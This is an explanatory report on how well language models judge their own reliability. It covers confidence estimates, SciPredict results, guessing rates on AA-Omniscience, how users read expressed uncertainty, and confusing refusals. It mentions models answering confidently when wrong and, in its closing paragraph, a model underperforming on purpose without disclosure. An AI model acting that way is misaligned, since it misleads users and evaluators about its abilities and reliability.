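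The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. After ten actions, for example, a model might estimate its chance of success at 85 per cent on a task it would solve and 65 per cent on one it would fail, but after fifty actions the estimates might be 92 and 88 per cent. A user would therefore learn more by asking about progress early than by asking near the end, when the answer would be reassuring in either case. However, several Sonnet models were better at distinguishing their successes from their failures when the prompt asked them to look back at the work they had submitted.

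The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and Barkan and colleagues expected that calibration could improve rapidly. But calibration showed no general trend across the GPT and Llama models, which is a reason not to assume that it has improved just because models are more capable.

### When experts predicted a model's errors better than the model did

On a harder task, predicting the results of scientific experiments, models' estimates of their own reliability were almost worthless. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) turned recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry into 405 questions that each described an experiment and asked how it would come out. They used only studies that appeared after March 2025, so that the models could not have learned the results in training, and they switched off web search.

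The 15 models got between 14 and 26 per cent of the questions right, and human experts got about 20 per cent. Both also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each answer, the question's difficulty, and its feasibility, meaning how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment.

The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the questions they considered least feasible to about 80 per cent on those they considered most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whatever feasibility or confidence they reported. But when Sehwag and colleagues sorted the models' answers by the experts' ratings, they found that the models did better on questions the experts had called feasible than on those the experts had called difficult.

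Human difficulty poorly predicted ChatGPT's results on Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems, but it partly reflected what adults had forgotten, whereas a feasibility rating depends mostly on the question. A person or a model might work out a result that follows from established principles, but both will probably fail if the result depends on a detail nobody has measured.

Luck may partly explain the models' poor showing. Two-fifths of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options. If each had one right option, blind guessing on those questions would get 10 to 13 per cent of the whole test right. When lucky guesses make up a large share of a model's right answers, even honest ratings cannot track its accuracy closely. But luck does not explain why the experts' ratings tracked it better.

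The experts were also unlike most users, since three-quarters of them held doctorates and the team matched them to questions in their own specialism. Even they gave the top feasibility rating to at most a fifth of the questions, if their accuracy at every rating lay between 5 and 80 per cent and averaged 20 per cent overall. A specialist can therefore pick out a small set of questions on which a model's answer deserves more trust, but a member of the public would probably have to rely on the model's own rating.

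Asking the models what information they lacked did not help much either. Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average but left the models' confidence roughly unchanged. When the models wrote their own background notes first, most of them became less accurate.

### How often models guess

Instead of giving a probability, a model can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models do this on factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. There are 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models have to answer them without web search or other tools. The test produces a guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate:

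guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate describes only what a model does when it fails to give one. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If a model with this rate got 65 of every 100 questions right, it would give wrong answers to 59 per cent of the other 35, which is about 21 of the 100 questions rather than 59.

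Other leading models guess much less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. It also gives the two Gemini models' accuracy and a net score for each model (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). We can estimate what happens to 100 questions from these figures.

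| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Share of right and wrong answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

For a user who cannot recognise a wrong answer, the guessing rate is roughly the share of the model's failures that the user won't notice. About half of Claude Opus 5.5's failures on this test would look like successes. With Gemini 4 Argon, about one in 25 would, so a user who kept track of the questions it declined could form a fairly accurate idea of which subjects it covers. However, Gemini 4 Argon gives 17 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 5.5.

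Differences this large between leading models suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how often a model guesses. Google's models changed greatly within a year. On an earlier version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88 per cent, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, and Artificial Analysis put its accuracy at 56 per cent, which makes about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. On the same version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 15 per cent and an accuracy of 50 per cent for that model, or seven or eight wrong answers. Wrong answers fell by about 31 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by only six. Zhou and colleagues had seen avoidance almost disappear by GPT-4, but it has returned in some models in a more useful form.

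Benchmarks may have discouraged models from telling users about their limits. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage developers to build models that attempt everything. The firm conceded that trying and possibly failing is useful for some work, such as writing new software, where the user can see whether the result runs.

Which policy suits a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and a declined question does neither, the net benefit of 100 questions is 65 − 17*c* with Claude Opus 5.5 and 58 − 5*c* with Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon is the better choice once *c* is above about 0.6. Argon's extra caution makes it a better choice than Opus 5.5 only when *c* is above about 1.1. The model that guesses might suit someone trying to remember the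 name of a film, but it is the wrong choice for someone checking the dose of a medicine.

A low guessing rate does not prove that a model is good at separating the questions it can answer from those it can't. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and the formula does not count right answers lost through excessive caution. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon got ten more right than Argon did. Carbon may have learned more facts, or it may have attempted questions that Argon declined but would have got right. The rates could also be quite different in products that let the model search the web.

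### How people read expressions of confidence

Most replies contain neither a refusal nor a probability, so users judge the answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in an LLM's answers with the model's own confidence, and called the difference the calibration gap. If the model's internal probabilities give an answer a 60 per cent chance of being right, and someone who reads its fluent explanation gives it 85 per cent, the gap is 25 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

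In announcing the results, UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimated the accuracy of the model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the team reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. The model already contained some of the information people needed, but its usual explanations did not convey it.

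The wording of a warning also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but"), people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This may be because people can read "it's not clear" as a remark about medicine, while "I'm not sure" is plainly about the answer.

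How much a phrase like "I'm not sure" helps users depends on which answers the model adds it to. For example, a model might get 20 of 100 answers wrong and add the phrase to 30 of them. If those 30 include 15 of the errors, a user who checks them all is left with five errors among the other 70 answers, or about 7 per cent. If the model adds the phrase at random, the same amount of checking finds only about six errors and leaves 14 among the other 70, so the error rate is still 20 per cent. The user may even be worse off than with no warnings, because answers without the phrase now seem safer than they are. Good wording can help users understand which answers are more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to distinguish them from the rest.

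### Refusals and unwillingness

The guessing rate treats all declined questions alike, but a model may decline for reasons unrelated to ability. Tang and colleagues note that researchers distinguish abstaining for lack of knowledge from refusing on technical or social grounds. A user may see the same "I can't help with that" whether the model lacks reliable information about a drug, cannot open the patient's file, or is following its developer's instruction not to discuss doses.

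A user who mistakes a policy refusal for an inability may stop asking the model about medicines, including questions it would answer well. Rephrasing the request may get an answer, which teaches the user that refusals depend on wording. That lesson is harmful if the model refuses the next question because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Tang and colleagues' survey focused on how refusals affected people seeking mental health support and did not measure how often they drew either conclusion.

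Some refusals are hard to recognise. Tang and colleagues count it as a refusal when a model avoids a request by changing the subject. A user who receives a pleasant reply about something else may think the model misunderstood, and so mistake a policy for a gap in linguistic coverage. Separate, consistent phrases for "I don't know", "I have no access to that" and "I'm not allowed to answer" would remove some of this confusion, if the model used the right one.

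A model can do poor work even when it is capable of better. If it did worse than it could on one kind of task and did not disclose this, someone who saw only those tasks would underestimate the model's abilities.
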